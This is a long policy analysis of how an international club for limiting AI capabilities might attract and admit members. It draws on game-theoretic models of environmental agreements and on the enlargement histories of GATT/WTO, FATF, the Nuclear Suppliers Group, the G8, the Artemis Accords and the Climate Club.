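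Members of a club decide together whether to contribute, and do so only if it benefits them as a group. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they would not contribute. Four members would each get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so they would contribute, and the six outsiders would get 4 each.

This club of four is stable because if one member left, the other three would stop contributing and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to zero. The members would gladly admit a fifth state, but an outsider gets 4 by staying out and would get only 1.5 by joining. The club therefore stops at four, and the ten states together get 26 instead of a possible 65.

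Barrett argues that members of a large group cannot credibly threaten to stop contributing unless everyone joins. If nine states were contributing and the tenth refused, each of the nine would lose its entire payoff of 5.5 by carrying out the threat.

A stable club can be large if its members have little to gain from cooperating. If the cost of contributing rises to 9.5, all ten states join, because the other nine would stop contributing if one stayed out, but each state then gains only 0.5. Barrett finds more generally that states sustain the broadest cooperation when they have the least to gain from it.

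The result also holds when members' contributions are not fixed. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published an example based on Barrett's work in which ten countries choose how much pollution to cut. Members pick the amount that is best for them as a group, so each cuts 80 units in a club of two, 120 in a club of three and 400 in a club of ten. Each new member therefore raises the amount every member must cut, which makes joining less attractive to the next country. The stable club has three members and achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

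These examples assume that states are identical, that everyone can see who contributes, and that members keep their promises. The ten-state version also assumes that every contribution is worth the same, which is a poor fit for a ceiling on capabilities. If the danger comes from whichever developer is furthest ahead, other states' restraint cannot keep a leading state safe while its own laboratories race. The United States and China therefore have less opportunity to free-ride on each other than in the example. Their problem is closer to the one in Fudenberg and Koh's racing model, where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. States further behind are more tempted to free-ride, because their laboratories can catch up while the leaders wait.

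### Adding a benefit for members only

Founders can make joining more attractive by adding a club good, worth *p* to each member after the cost of providing it. A state that joins pays 3.5, gets 1 back from its own contribution and also receives *p*. If the existing members will contribute whether or not the state joins, it gains from joining only if *p* exceeds 2.5.

The value of *p* may depend on the number of members, *n*. Suppose sharing dilutes it, so that *p* = 4 − 0.2*n*. Alternatively, suppose it grows with membership, so that *p* = 0.45*n*.

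| Members, including the newcomer | Benefit that shrinks | Benefit that grows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 3.15 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

With the shrinking benefit, a seventh state joins because 2.6 is just enough, but an eighth stays out. Growth stops at seven.

With the growing benefit, the club's final size depends on how many states found it. If six states found the club, a seventh gains by joining, which makes joining still better for an eighth, and the club grows to ten. A founding group of four shrinks to three, because a member gets 2.3 by staying and 3 by leaving. The remaining three stay because two members could not profitably continue alone. With five founders, a member would gain 0.25 by leaving and a sixth state would gain 0.2 by joining, so the outcome depends on who moves first.

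This qualifies the advice to start small, since a club whose benefits grow with membership can be too small to attract anyone.

How a club's growth affects the value of membership depends on the benefit it offers. Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2017), in *The Club Approach*, point out that preferential access to members' markets becomes more valuable as more large economies join. Access to a new technology, which is most of what an AI club could offer, probably becomes less valuable, because each member's competitive advantage shrinks when more countries have it.

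### When members refuse a newcomer

Members also have to want the applicant, and they should admit a state only if its contribution is worth more to them than the dilution of their club good and the added security risk combined. In the example, a newcomer's contribution is worth 1 to each existing member. If admitting the newcomer dilutes their club good by 0.2, they still gain 0.8. But if the expected damage to each of them from sharing secrets with another government exceeds 0.8, they will turn the applicant away even though it wants to join.

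The risk of a leak grows with membership. If each government independently has a 2% chance per year of losing a shared secret, the annual chance of a leak is about 10% for a club of five and 33% for a club of twenty. This matters a great deal if members hold copies of a jointly developed model, but very little if they only exchange incident reports written for publication.

The states easiest to recruit may also have the least to contribute. A state with no frontier laboratory adds little to anyone's safety by accepting a capability ceiling, though it might usefully promise not to host laboratories that want to escape the rules.

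Research on environmental agreements has found a similar mismatch. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) discusses a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which countries differ in their costs and benefits. Large coalitions can be stable, but only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. An AI body could likewise gain dozens of members while hardly increasing the share of frontier development under its rules.

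### Persuading the state that is ahead

The country with the best laboratories may have another reason to refuse if it expects to win the AI race. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that the most powerful states will join only if doing so serves their national security and economic interests.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this choice for two rival states or blocs. Cooperation is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the leader's chance of winning if it does not, the leader prefers to cooperate when *W*(1 − *d*)*q* is less than 1.

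Suppose that winning is worth 1.5, an equal agreement is worth 1, and the chance of catastrophe from racing is 10%. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse an equal agreement. It would join if the other side offered concessions worth more than 0.08. It would join without concessions if it thought the chance of catastrophe was 20%, because racing would then be worth only 0.96.

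The model suggests that evidence of danger can sometimes replace a concession. But its results depend heavily on the value of winning, which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. Including this preference would make racing more attractive than it is in the model.

### What climate simulations suggest

Economists have studied club growth most closely for climate change. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, simulated a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. The tariff is meant to get countries to join, so it applies even to goods whose production causes little pollution.

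Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined when the tariff was zero. With a carbon price of $25 per ton, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the club achieved more than 90% of the possible gains with a tariff of at least 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in all the regions.

The tariff could strongly affect a country's decision to join. If the carbon price were $25, the tariff were 4% and the other high-income countries had already joined, the United States would be $44.1 billion a year better off joining than staying out. Without the tariff, it would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining.

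A stricter target could also reduce what a club achieved. At medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than aiming for $50, because most regions preferred to pay the penalty. Raising the target makes compliance more expensive without raising the cost of the tariff. An AI club with a fixed set of benefits would face the same limit, because a laboratory's home country will stay out if a rule's burden on it outweighs those benefits.

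Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments first change trade law to allow the tariffs. He also warns that linking climate policy to trade could endanger the open trading system. The Climate Club that the G7 founded in 2022 has no such tariff. Nordhaus's model also leaves out any threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic, and he expects such a threshold to raise different problems for a club's design. Many AI proposals are about thresholds of this kind.

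Nordhaus begins with a finished set of rules and asks who would accept them, while Hovi and colleagues simulate how a club grows from a few enthusiastic founders. Their model has 141 actors, with the European Union counted as one. Members must spend at least 1% of their national income on reducing emissions, and in return get preferential access to one another's markets. Any country that meets the spending requirement may join.

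In some runs, members can also make conditional commitments, promising to cut emissions further if a particular country joins. The table gives the share of world emissions that the club eventually covers. For a club of the United States and the European Union, the small market benefit raises each member's income by about 0.3% and the medium one by about 0.6%.

| Founders | Small market benefit | Medium market benefit | Medium benefit with conditional commitments |
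|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41% | 47% | 77% |
| European Union | 36% | 61% | 79% |
| United States and European Union | 50% | 61% | 79% |
| China | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| 30 countries most vulnerable to climate change | 30% | 30% | 80% |

Without either incentive, none of these five founding groups survived. The thirty vulnerable countries had the most to gain from climate action but only 1.5% of world income. With market access alone, they recruited just one more country, China, which already had a strong interest in limiting climate change. The governments that called in September 2026 for mandatory AI testing have much larger economies than those thirty, but they too care about a problem that mostly originates elsewhere.

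Conditional commitments are the more promising idea for AI, because they don't require members to hand over technology. The United States could, for example, offer to accept a lower capability ceiling if China did the same. Hovi and colleagues assume that everyone believes such offers and that members keep their promises, which is optimistic for two military rivals. When Hovi and colleagues took past military disputes into account, they found that deals between the largest emitters became harder to reach.

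Both studies are simulations, and their results have not yet been tested in a real climate club. Hovi and colleagues note that existing clubs offered neither exclusive benefits nor conditional commitments, and had done no better than the UN climate talks. That record fits the theory, but it doesn't show that a club with those incentives would succeed.

### What could an AI club offer?

One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves. The main benefits an AI club could offer vary widely in how well they meet this condition.

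| Benefit | Who controls it | Can members exclude outsiders? | What outsiders can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chip companies and the governments that license exports | Mostly | Domestic chips, smuggled chips, rented computing power |
| Access to frontier models | Developers and their home governments | Yes, while the models stay on secure servers | Open-weight models |
| Safety information | Laboratories and government testing institutes | Only until someone publishes it | Public research |
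| Access to markets | Governments of large economies | Yes, but outsiders may retaliate | Other markets |

Chips are the easiest of the technical benefits to withhold, because few companies can make the best ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that came close to making them a club good. It gave 18 partners almost unrestricted access to advanced American chips, set limits for most other countries and kept existing bans on sales to China. In May 2025, before most of the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it.

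Under that rule, the United States alone decided which countries belonged to the favoured group, and it left out some of its own allies, including Poland. A body of middle powers could not offer American chips without US permission. The United States may prefer to negotiate chip sales with one country at a time, since that gives it more influence over each buyer.

Companies can withhold their models too, as OpenAI did in July 2024 when it began blocking access from China to the service programmers use to run its models. Withholding stops working once a capable model is available with open weights, because anyone can then download it and run it on their own computers, and neither the developer nor its government can take it back.

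Open-weight models can weaken a club even if they are worse than the best closed ones. In the ten-state example, suppose that access to members' models is worth 3, which is enough to make a state join. If an open-weight model gives every state a benefit of 1 for free, membership adds only 2, and the state stays out. The benefit a club can offer is therefore the lead its models have over those that anyone can download. DeepSeek's open-weight model of January 2025 showed how quickly such a lead can narrow.

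Safety information works poorly as a reward for joining because members usually benefit when outsiders have it too. If a laboratory discovers how to stop its models from deceiving their testers, keeping the method from a rival country would make everyone less safe. Hovi and colleagues report that Scott Barrett made a similar objection to climate clubs based on joint research. He argued that treaties often require countries to cooperate on research but do not encourage them to keep the results from non-members. Members would have good reason to keep some safety information secret, such as details of an unfixed software flaw or instructions for producing a dangerous capability, but they would also hesitate to share it with a newcomer.

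Access to markets can attract states to join without giving them AI technology. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed this approach in *International governance of civilian AI* in August 2023. A new international organisation would certify jurisdictions, rather than individual companies or models, if their governments regulated AI to an agreed standard. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. Certification could require a country to apply both bans, so each new member would make it more costly for the rest to stay out.

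This resembles the growing benefit in the ten-state example, but the threat may be too large to be believable. Many companies now use AI somewhere in design, accounting or logistics, so a literal ban could cover much of what a country sells. In Nordhaus's model, members gain from charging a small tariff, but they would lose heavily from banning most imports from China or the United States, and both countries would know this.

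Outsiders may also retaliate against a club. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules disadvantaged American companies. That October, after Washington extended its export restrictions to more Chinese-owned companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Market access seems more useful for bringing in medium-sized economies than for forcing the United States or China to join.

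Members could also pay states to join. Nordhaus left payments out of the model because arguments over how to divide them can break up a club. If three members share a surplus of 300 equally, two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a similar deal could overturn any other division. An AI body that planned to distribute income from a joint project would need to settle the shares in advance. A model in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* includes "supporters", which back an agreement without becoming members. A rich country without a frontier laboratory might support an AI agreement by paying for inspections.

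### Attracting members without spreading the technology

Chips and models are useful rewards for joining a club because they increase a country's AI capability, but this also makes them dangerous to spread. For example, a country with no frontier laboratory might join, promise to respect the club's capability ceiling and receive a large supply of advanced chips. A few years later it may have the engineers and data centres to build a frontier model. It could then leave the club, keep the chips and use them to exceed the ceiling.

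Members can reduce this risk by providing access without ownership. They can let a newcomer use a model that runs on members' servers, and cut off access if the newcomer leaves. They can also build data centres for the newcomer on their own territory. But a government will value such access less than chips it controls, because its hospitals, companies and army might come to depend on something that foreign powers control.

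Aarne and Petrie discuss a technical version of the same idea, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would have a secure processor that could prove what the chip was doing or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. The rules would expire unless designated governments approved an extension. The chip could then fall back to a basic setting that still allowed small computations, so a state that left the club would keep its chips but lose much of their value.

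No such system is ready to support an international agreement. Aarne and Petrie consider the fallback setting very hard to build into early versions, and they warn that governments with the power to refuse an extension could use it to coerce everyone else. A design weakness might also let one state escape the limits while its rivals remained bound. Making such chips safer for the countries that supply them also leaves the countries that receive them less independent.

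Technology sharing will therefore tend to attract states that have no frontier laboratory and few other ways to get one. It is less likely to persuade China, which is building its own chip industry largely to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The United States could offer to relax its chip controls, but China would then have more computing power if it broke its promises. The safest offer the two countries can make each other is to restrain their own laboratories, as long as each can check that the other is doing so.

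### Joining and then cheating

A state might also join for the benefits and secretly break the rules. Barrett considers this the smaller problem because any punishment strong enough to keep members from leaving is also strong enough to keep them from cheating. That holds in Barrett's model because everyone can see what everyone else does, but a laboratory may be able to hide a training run for months.

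A simple model published online in 2026 treats joining and obeying as separate decisions by a developer. Membership is worth *V*, and following the rules costs *C*. A cheat avoids that cost and gains an extra *G*, but spends *H* on hiding the violation. Inspectors punish a cheat with probability *r* and mistakenly punish an honest member with probability *e*. The penalty *F* then has to lie between two limits:

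(*G* + *C* − *H*) / (*r* − *e*) < *F* < (*V* − *C*) / *e*

If the penalty is below the lower limit, developers gain by cheating, and if it is above the upper limit, an honest developer would rather stay out than risk a false accusation. With the model's illustrative values (*V* = 0.48, *C* = 0.2, *G* = 0.35, *H* = 0.1, *r* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.06), any penalty between about 1.0 and 4.7 avoids both problems. If inspectors caught only a quarter of cheats and wrongly punished 15% of honest members, no penalty would work, because it would have to be above 4.5 to deter cheating and below 1.9 to keep honest developers in.

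Harsher penalties are therefore a poor substitute for better inspection. In this model, membership also becomes more valuable as the club covers more frontier development. With a penalty of 1.46, a developer that intends to obey gains from joining only once the club covers more than 36% of frontier development, so a small club may fail to attract even these developers. The values are invented, however, and the payoff from staying out is always zero, so the model leaves out free-riding, which was the main reason to stay out in the ten-state example.

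The risk of cheating also makes members more reluctant to admit newcomers. If they think an applicant is as likely to cheat as to comply, its promised contribution of 1 is worth only 0.5 to each of them. Subtracting 0.2 for dilution leaves 0.3, so they would turn the applicant away if their loss from the security risk exceeded that amount. The threshold would be 0.8 for an applicant they fully trusted. Better verification could therefore let a club admit states it would otherwise refuse.

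## What happened when clubs in other fields enlarged?

Some real clubs have grown large, although free-riding keeps clubs small in Barrett's models. Others grew by requiring very little of new members, or stopped growing because a member objected. The six clubs below cover different subjects, and enlargement went better for some than for others.

| Club | Founders | Members now | Who decides on entry | Change in what members must do |
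|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), since 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) | 23 countries, 1948 | 166 at the end of 2024 | Two thirds of members on paper, consensus in practice | Much more, until talks stalled in the 2000s |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | G7, European Commission and 8 other countries, 1989 | 38 countries and jurisdictions (Russia suspended) and 2 regional organisations | Members, by consensus | Much more |
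| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 7 countries, 1975 | 48 | Members, by consensus | More, with an exception for India |
| G7, for a time the G8 | 6 countries in 1975, Canada in 1976 | 7, after Russia's membership from 1998 to 2014 | Members, by consensus | Little |
| Artemis Accords | 8 countries, 2020 | 77 | Nobody, since any state can sign | None |
| Climate Club | G7, 2022 | More than 40 | Open to states that accept its terms | None |

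### Trade: a year for South Korea, fifteen for China

GATT's members promised to lower their tariffs and to give one another the best terms they gave anyone. Each new member opened another market to the rest, so membership became more valuable as the club grew. Membership still grew slowly, and *Joining the Club* (Davis and Wilf, 2017) reports that fewer than half of the world's countries belonged in 1960, twelve years after the agreement took effect.

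An applicant negotiated with a working party that any member could join. Some working parties had only a handful of members, while Russia's had about 50. The rules did not say how open an applicant's economy had to be, so members could ask a great deal of one country and almost nothing of another. Former colonies of members could skip the negotiation, and 64 countries did so.

GATT members used their discretion over admission for political ends. When Japan applied in 1952, other members feared its exports, but the United States wanted its ally admitted and offered tariff cuts to countries that made concessions to Japan. Japan joined in 1955 without conceding much. South Korea applied in 1966 and joined the next year, after three meetings and an assurance that it would not have to open its market significantly.

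Communist Poland joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1967 because the United States hoped to draw it away from Moscow. Poland kept its planned economy and promised to import more from members each year instead of accepting the usual limits on tariffs. Bulgaria, which was closer to the Soviet Union, applied in 1986 and waited until 1990 for its working party to start meeting.

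China also applied in 1986. Talks were advancing quickly until the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, when members suspended them. After the talks resumed in 1992, members demanded much larger changes to China's trade policy and regulation, and China joined only in 2001. Davis and Wilf calculate, by extrapolating from earlier research, that China's trade in 2001 might have been more than twice as large if it had joined in 1989. Trade rose from 25% of China's national income when it applied to 43% when it joined, which fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's expectation that outsiders join as their policies converge with members'.

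GATT deepened even as it enlarged. The economists Chad Bown and Douglas Irwin put the average tariff of its main participants at about 22% in 1947, and it was below 5% after the Uruguay Round ended in 1994. Most of the cuts came from rich members, which bargained with one another and let developing countries keep high barriers. This resembles Gilligan's solution, in which a broad agreement can be deep because its members accept different obligations.

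That arrangement changed in 1995. The United States and the European Community put nearly all the results of the Uruguay Round into a single package, joined the new WTO on that basis and left the old agreement. Other countries then had to accept the package or lose their guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

Joining also became harder. *Increased Legalization or Politicalization?*, which compares entry to GATT and the WTO, puts the average WTO accession at ten years. In *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, Allee and Scalera (2012) compare governments that joined within days and left their trade policy unchanged with governments that spent more than a decade making large changes. They argue that the slower group gained more from membership because it had opened its economies further. Easy entry therefore increased the number of members faster than it increased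 trade.

The WTO has found it difficult to deepen its members' commitments. Members began a new round of talks in Doha in 2001 but never reached the broad agreement they had planned. Stone (2023), in a review of Davis's book *Discriminatory Clubs*, links the deadlock to the growth in membership and observes that trade bargaining moved to agreements among smaller groups. Size is probably only part of the explanation. The talks came closest to success in July 2008, but broke down mainly because the United States and India could not agree on how far poor countries could protect farmers from surges in imports. Those two would have disagreed in a much smaller organisation too. The full membership has since agreed on narrower subjects, including customs procedures and fishing subsidies.

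### Does politics decide who gets in?

Japan, Poland and China could be unusual cases, so Davis and Wilf also tested the pattern statistically. They recorded when each country became free to apply to GATT or the WTO, when it applied and when it joined, from 1948 to 2014. Their main analysis of applications covers up to 144 countries, of which 137 applied. They used a Cox model to estimate how a characteristic, such as having allies among the members, changes the rate at which countries that have not yet applied do so in a given year.

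Three measures represent political alignment with the members: how many of a country's military allies already belong, how similarly it votes to the United States in the UN General Assembly (from −100 to 100), and how democratic the country is (from −10 to 10). The model also controls for the size and wealth of the country's economy, its openness to trade, how much it trades with members, the Cold War and several other factors.

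| Difference between two otherwise similar countries | Rate of applying | Rate of completing negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| One more ally among the members | 6% higher | No clear difference |
| One point more similar to the United States in UN voting | 1.3% higher | 1.1% higher |
| One point more democratic | 6% higher | 4% higher, but less certain |

One point is a tiny difference on the voting similarity scale, on which Bulgaria averaged about −44 in the early 1980s and Bolivia about −6 in the decades before 1987. By the model's estimate, a country like Bolivia would apply at a rate about 60% higher than a country like Bulgaria. In its first year of eligibility, it would be 23 percentage points more likely to have applied, and the gap would peak at 32 points in the thirty-ninth year.

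Larger economies also applied sooner. But once Davis and Wilf included the political measures, neither a country's openness to trade nor the share of its trade with members had a clear effect on how soon it applied, which is surprising for a trade organisation.

The results do not show that alignment itself caused countries to join. Davis and Wilf say their data cannot settle this, and Stone suggests that voting with the United States may reflect shared ideology or culture more than security interests. Stone also asks whether unfriendly countries stayed away only because they expected a refusal. The former colonies provide a partial answer, because members could not refuse them or demand concessions, yet the colonies more closely aligned with members still applied sooner.

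In *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), Davis extends the argument to international organisations in general. Most founding agreements set vague entry criteria and require a vote of the members, which lets members favour friends and delay rivals. In *Who Joins the Club?* (2025), Davis describes geopolitical alignment as the main predictor of membership, although trade ties also matter.

The evidence that alliances predict membership covers 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014. For every state, organisation and year, the analysis compares whether the state was a member with the share of the other members that were its allies. Raising that share from 15% to 42%, a typical difference in the data, increases the probability of membership from about 35% to 41%. An alliance with the member that has the largest economy adds 12 percentage points. In a further test that allows some decisions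 to follow alliances and others to follow trade, alliances better explain 44% of the observations and trade the other 56%, so calling alliances the "main predictor" of membership slightly overstates their role in economic organisations.

Alliances matter more than twice as much for security organisations, and least for environmental ones. They also matter less where the founding rules make it hard for anyone to join. An AI body that compared dangerous military capabilities would therefore probably choose members largely by alliance. One that collected incident reports might be able to ignore alliances, as many environmental bodies do.

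Chinese-led bodies may grow differently. *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, by the political scientist Allison Carnegie (2024), discusses research on the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2016. That research describes a strategy of bringing in countries with which China had weak ties. WAICO's founders include both close partners of China and countries that also work with the West, so both strategies may have been used there.

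### How FATF put pressure on outsiders

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it without a treaty at a summit in July 1989 and, according to FATF, invited eight other countries to take part. FATF now lists 38 countries and jurisdictions as members, including China, India and Saudi Arabia.

Most countries cannot join FATF. Among other conditions, a country must be strategically important, have already made it a crime to launder the proceeds of serious crimes, and make a political commitment to implement FATF's recommendations within three years (Congressional Research Service, 2012). According to the anti-corruption research centre U4, strategic importance can mean a large population, a large economy or a developed banking sector. Other countries belong to nine regional bodies that apply the same standards.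 FATF and these bodies together cover more than 200 countries and territories.

FATF could not ignore countries outside its membership because, as its *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* explains, criminals can move their money to wherever the controls are weakest. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative. Four of them, including the Bahamas and Liechtenstein, changed enough to come off the list within a year. Russia, which was also listed, came off in October 2002 after passing new laws and joined FATF in June 2003. By October 2006 the list was empty.

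FATF now publishes two lists. It asks its members to apply extra checks to countries on the "black list" and, in the most serious cases, countermeasures. It does not ask for extra checks on countries on the "grey list", which have promised to fix specific weaknesses by a deadline. FATF added no countries to the black list in October 2026, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA.

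Much of the pressure comes from banks and investors, who read the lists and become more careful about dealing with listed countries. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its national income. Other research has found smaller effects, and listed countries often have other problems that deter investors. But governments clearly dislike being listed. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to criminalise terrorist financing.

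FATF's demands grew along with its membership. It published 40 recommendations on money laundering in 1990. In October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, it added eight on terrorist financing, and later a ninth. According to a history by FATF, members agreed to implement these quickly and then reviewed one another's progress. By 2019, FATF's mandate also covered the financing of weapons of mass destruction (FATF, 2019).

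Better laws have not always produced better results. FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that far fewer used them effectively. FATF has also applied pressure unevenly. The United States and Australia both exempted lawyers and estate agents from their rules for years, contrary to the recommendations, but FATF did not list either country. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Ukraine's later requests to blacklist Russia failed.

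### Artemis and the Climate Club: many members, few duties

The Artemis Accords have gained almost one signatory a month since October 2020. A government joins by sending its signature to the United States, and the other signatories do not vote on its admission. The text repeats parts of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and adds some political promises, such as publishing scientific data and avoiding interference with other countries' work on the Moon. Most of these promises require no action from a country with no space programme.

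Countries sign the Artemis Accords partly to improve their relations with Washington and their chances of a role in the American lunar programme, although signing doesn't guarantee a role. India stayed out at first but signed in June 2023, so the accords have attracted at least one major space power. China and Russia remain outside and lead a rival project for a lunar base. An American law has restricted cooperation between NASA and China since 2011, and the head of Russia's space agency called the American programme too US-centric. Thailand and Senegal have joined both the accords and the rival project.

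The text of the Artemis Accords has not changed since 2020. The signatories have held workshops on how to apply it, but have taken on no new duties. Even so, the accords may have weakened a more demanding agreement. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls for an international system to share the benefits of lunar resources, and only about 17 states belong to it. Saudi Arabia, a former member, signed the accords in July 2022 and gave notice six months later that it would leave the Moon Agreement.

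The Climate Club reduced its demands before it opened. Nordhaus had proposed a tariff on outsiders, and Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, promoted the idea of a club within the G7. The terms the G7 agreed on in December 2022 did not include the tariff. The United States had no national carbon price to serve as a common standard, and many developing countries saw climate tariffs as protectionism. The club opened to all countries a year later with 36 members, but China and India have not joined. Members compare ways of measuring emissions from industries such as steel and cement, and help poorer members find money for cleaner factories.

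The European Union has come closer to a penalty by acting alone. Since January 2026 it has charged importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the emissions from producing them, with a reduction if the exporting country has already put a price on those emissions. Türkiye, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market, partly because of the coming charge. A single large market can therefore put pressure on outsiders before any club agrees on a penalty.

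### Nuclear suppliers and the veto over India

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. The group had grown to 15 countries by the time it published its first guidelines in 1978. It then did not meet again until March 1991. Over the following months, international inspectors discovered how much equipment Iraq had bought abroad for a secret weapons programme.

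The revived group tightened its rules while taking in new members. In 1992 its members agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear sites under international inspection, with exceptions for the five recognised nuclear powers. They also drew up a list of industrial equipment that could help to make a bomb. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil joined between 1994 and 1996, after giving up secret nuclear programmes and accepting inspections. China joined in 2004. These countries changed their policies before joining, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend.

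India, by contrast, wanted to buy foreign reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons and staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the United States, which wanted closer ties with India, asked the group to exempt India from the 1992 rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted, but gave way within weeks under heavy American pressure. In 2016 India applied for membership, again with American support. This time China objected that India had not signed the treaty, and the members could not agree, so India is still not a member.

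The same consensus rule applied to both disputes, but the outcome depended on who objected. Small countries could delay the exemption but could not hold out against the United States, while China could refuse indefinitely. China's argument also had some merit, because belonging to the treaty or a similar one is one of the factors members are supposed to consider. India's supporters replied that France had been a founder but did not join the treaty until 1992.

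Pakistan, India's rival, applied a few days after India. If India joined first, it could block Pakistan permanently, so the order of entry mattered as much as the applicants' merits. An AI body that decided by consensus could face the same problem with any pair of rivals, unless it admitted both at once.

The group has kept working despite the deadlock. In 2011 members tightened their conditions for selling uranium enrichment technology, and they have continued to update their lists. India says that it follows the guidelines voluntarily, and the 2008 exemption already lets it import reactors and fuel, so it mainly lacks status and a vote.

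### Letting a rival in

Russia joined the G7 in stages. Its presidents attended parts of the summits from the early 1990s, and it became a full member of the group, then called the G8, in 1998. Its economy was smaller than those of the other members, and it defaulted on part of its debt that August. Western leaders admitted it mainly to support President Boris Yeltsin's reforms and to make NATO's expansion easier for Moscow to accept. The finance ministers of the seven older members continued to meet without Russia to do the group's economic work.

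In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the other seven G8 leaders suspended its participation and moved the next summit from Sochi to Brussels. They needed only a joint statement, because the G8 had no treaty to amend and no formal right of membership. Excluding Russia was much harder in the G20, a broader group than the seven allies. When Australia, the G20 host that year, raised the possibility of excluding President Putin, the foreign ministers of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa objected, and Putin attended.

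Russia's sixteen years in the group did produce a useful programme. In 2002 the G8 agreed to spend up to $20 billion over ten years on securing or destroying weapons materials, initially in Russia. Some of this work, such as dismantling Russian submarines, would have been very hard without Russian consent. The programme continued after Russia's membership ended and has since expanded to other countries.

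Carnegie describes the dilemma of whether to admit a rival. If membership changes a rival's behaviour, members should admit it early, because they have the most to gain from making it friendlier. Even a rival that stays unfriendly may be easier to restrain from inside. But membership may instead make the rival richer and stronger, and once it has a vote it can block decisions or turn the organisation towards its own aims. A country may also reform to get in, then reverse its reforms once members have given away their main reward, membership itself.

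Davis notes that many now ask whether admitting China to the WTO was a mistake, given China's economic gains and doubts about its compliance with the rules. Carnegie also reports the opposite view, that conflict between China and the United States would have come sooner or been worse without the trade ties. Nobody can observe what would have happened if China had stayed out, so the argument is unlikely to be settled.

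An agreement to limit AI capabilities, with inspections but no sharing of models, would avoid much of this dilemma. The United States would give China less than WTO members did when they opened their markets, and would learn more about Chinese laboratories.

### Could an AI body grow in these ways?

Lowering the demands on members is the quickest way for a club to grow, and it would suit an AI body that wanted a common format for incident reports. The danger is that members never take on more serious duties. Neither the Artemis Accords nor the Climate Club has added duties so far, but both are young. GATT also admitted many countries on easy terms, and its richer members still went on cutting their tariffs. France did not have to raise its tariffs because Poland joined. By contrast, a capability ceiling would fail if a newcomer with a frontier laboratory were admitted on easy terms, because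 one laboratory above the ceiling could endanger everyone.

Pressure on outsiders worked for FATF because its members controlled access to the main financial centres, which nearly everyone needed. An AI body could publish a similar list of countries that let developers avoid testing or hide large data centres. Chip companies, cloud providers and insurers might then become more careful about doing business there, as banks did with countries on FATF's list. This could stop small countries from sheltering laboratories that wanted to escape the rules. It would be a poor way to restrain the United States or China, since FATF has never listed either.

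A club protects its rules best by waiting for outsiders to adopt similar policies before admitting them. Argentina and Brazil had already accepted inspections when they joined the NSG, so admitting them did not weaken it. But they changed course largely because civilian governments had replaced military ones, something the suppliers had little to do with. A group of AI states could similarly write strict rules and wait for others to accept them, but it would have to hope for a change of policy in Beijing or Washington that it could do little to bring about.

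A veto over admission can stop an unsuitable applicant from weakening demanding rules, but it can also let one member use the body in an unrelated dispute. The United States blocked WTO accession talks with Iran until 2005, nine years after Iran applied, and then agreed to them as an incentive in negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. If an AI body admitted states by consensus, any member could demand concessions on unrelated matters in return for its vote.

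When a club grows too broad to do more, some members often start a narrower one, which can keep its standards but must again work out how to grow. Davis calls the original club's problem overexpansion. Members admit friends for political reasons and have almost no means of removing them later, so the organisation becomes less effective. Stone's example is Britain, which championed the European Union's eastward expansion and then left, partly because of the effects of that expansion. Something similar may already be happening in AI, where ten of Pax Silica's members made further promises of their own in November 2026.

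### Clubs that are missing from the comparison

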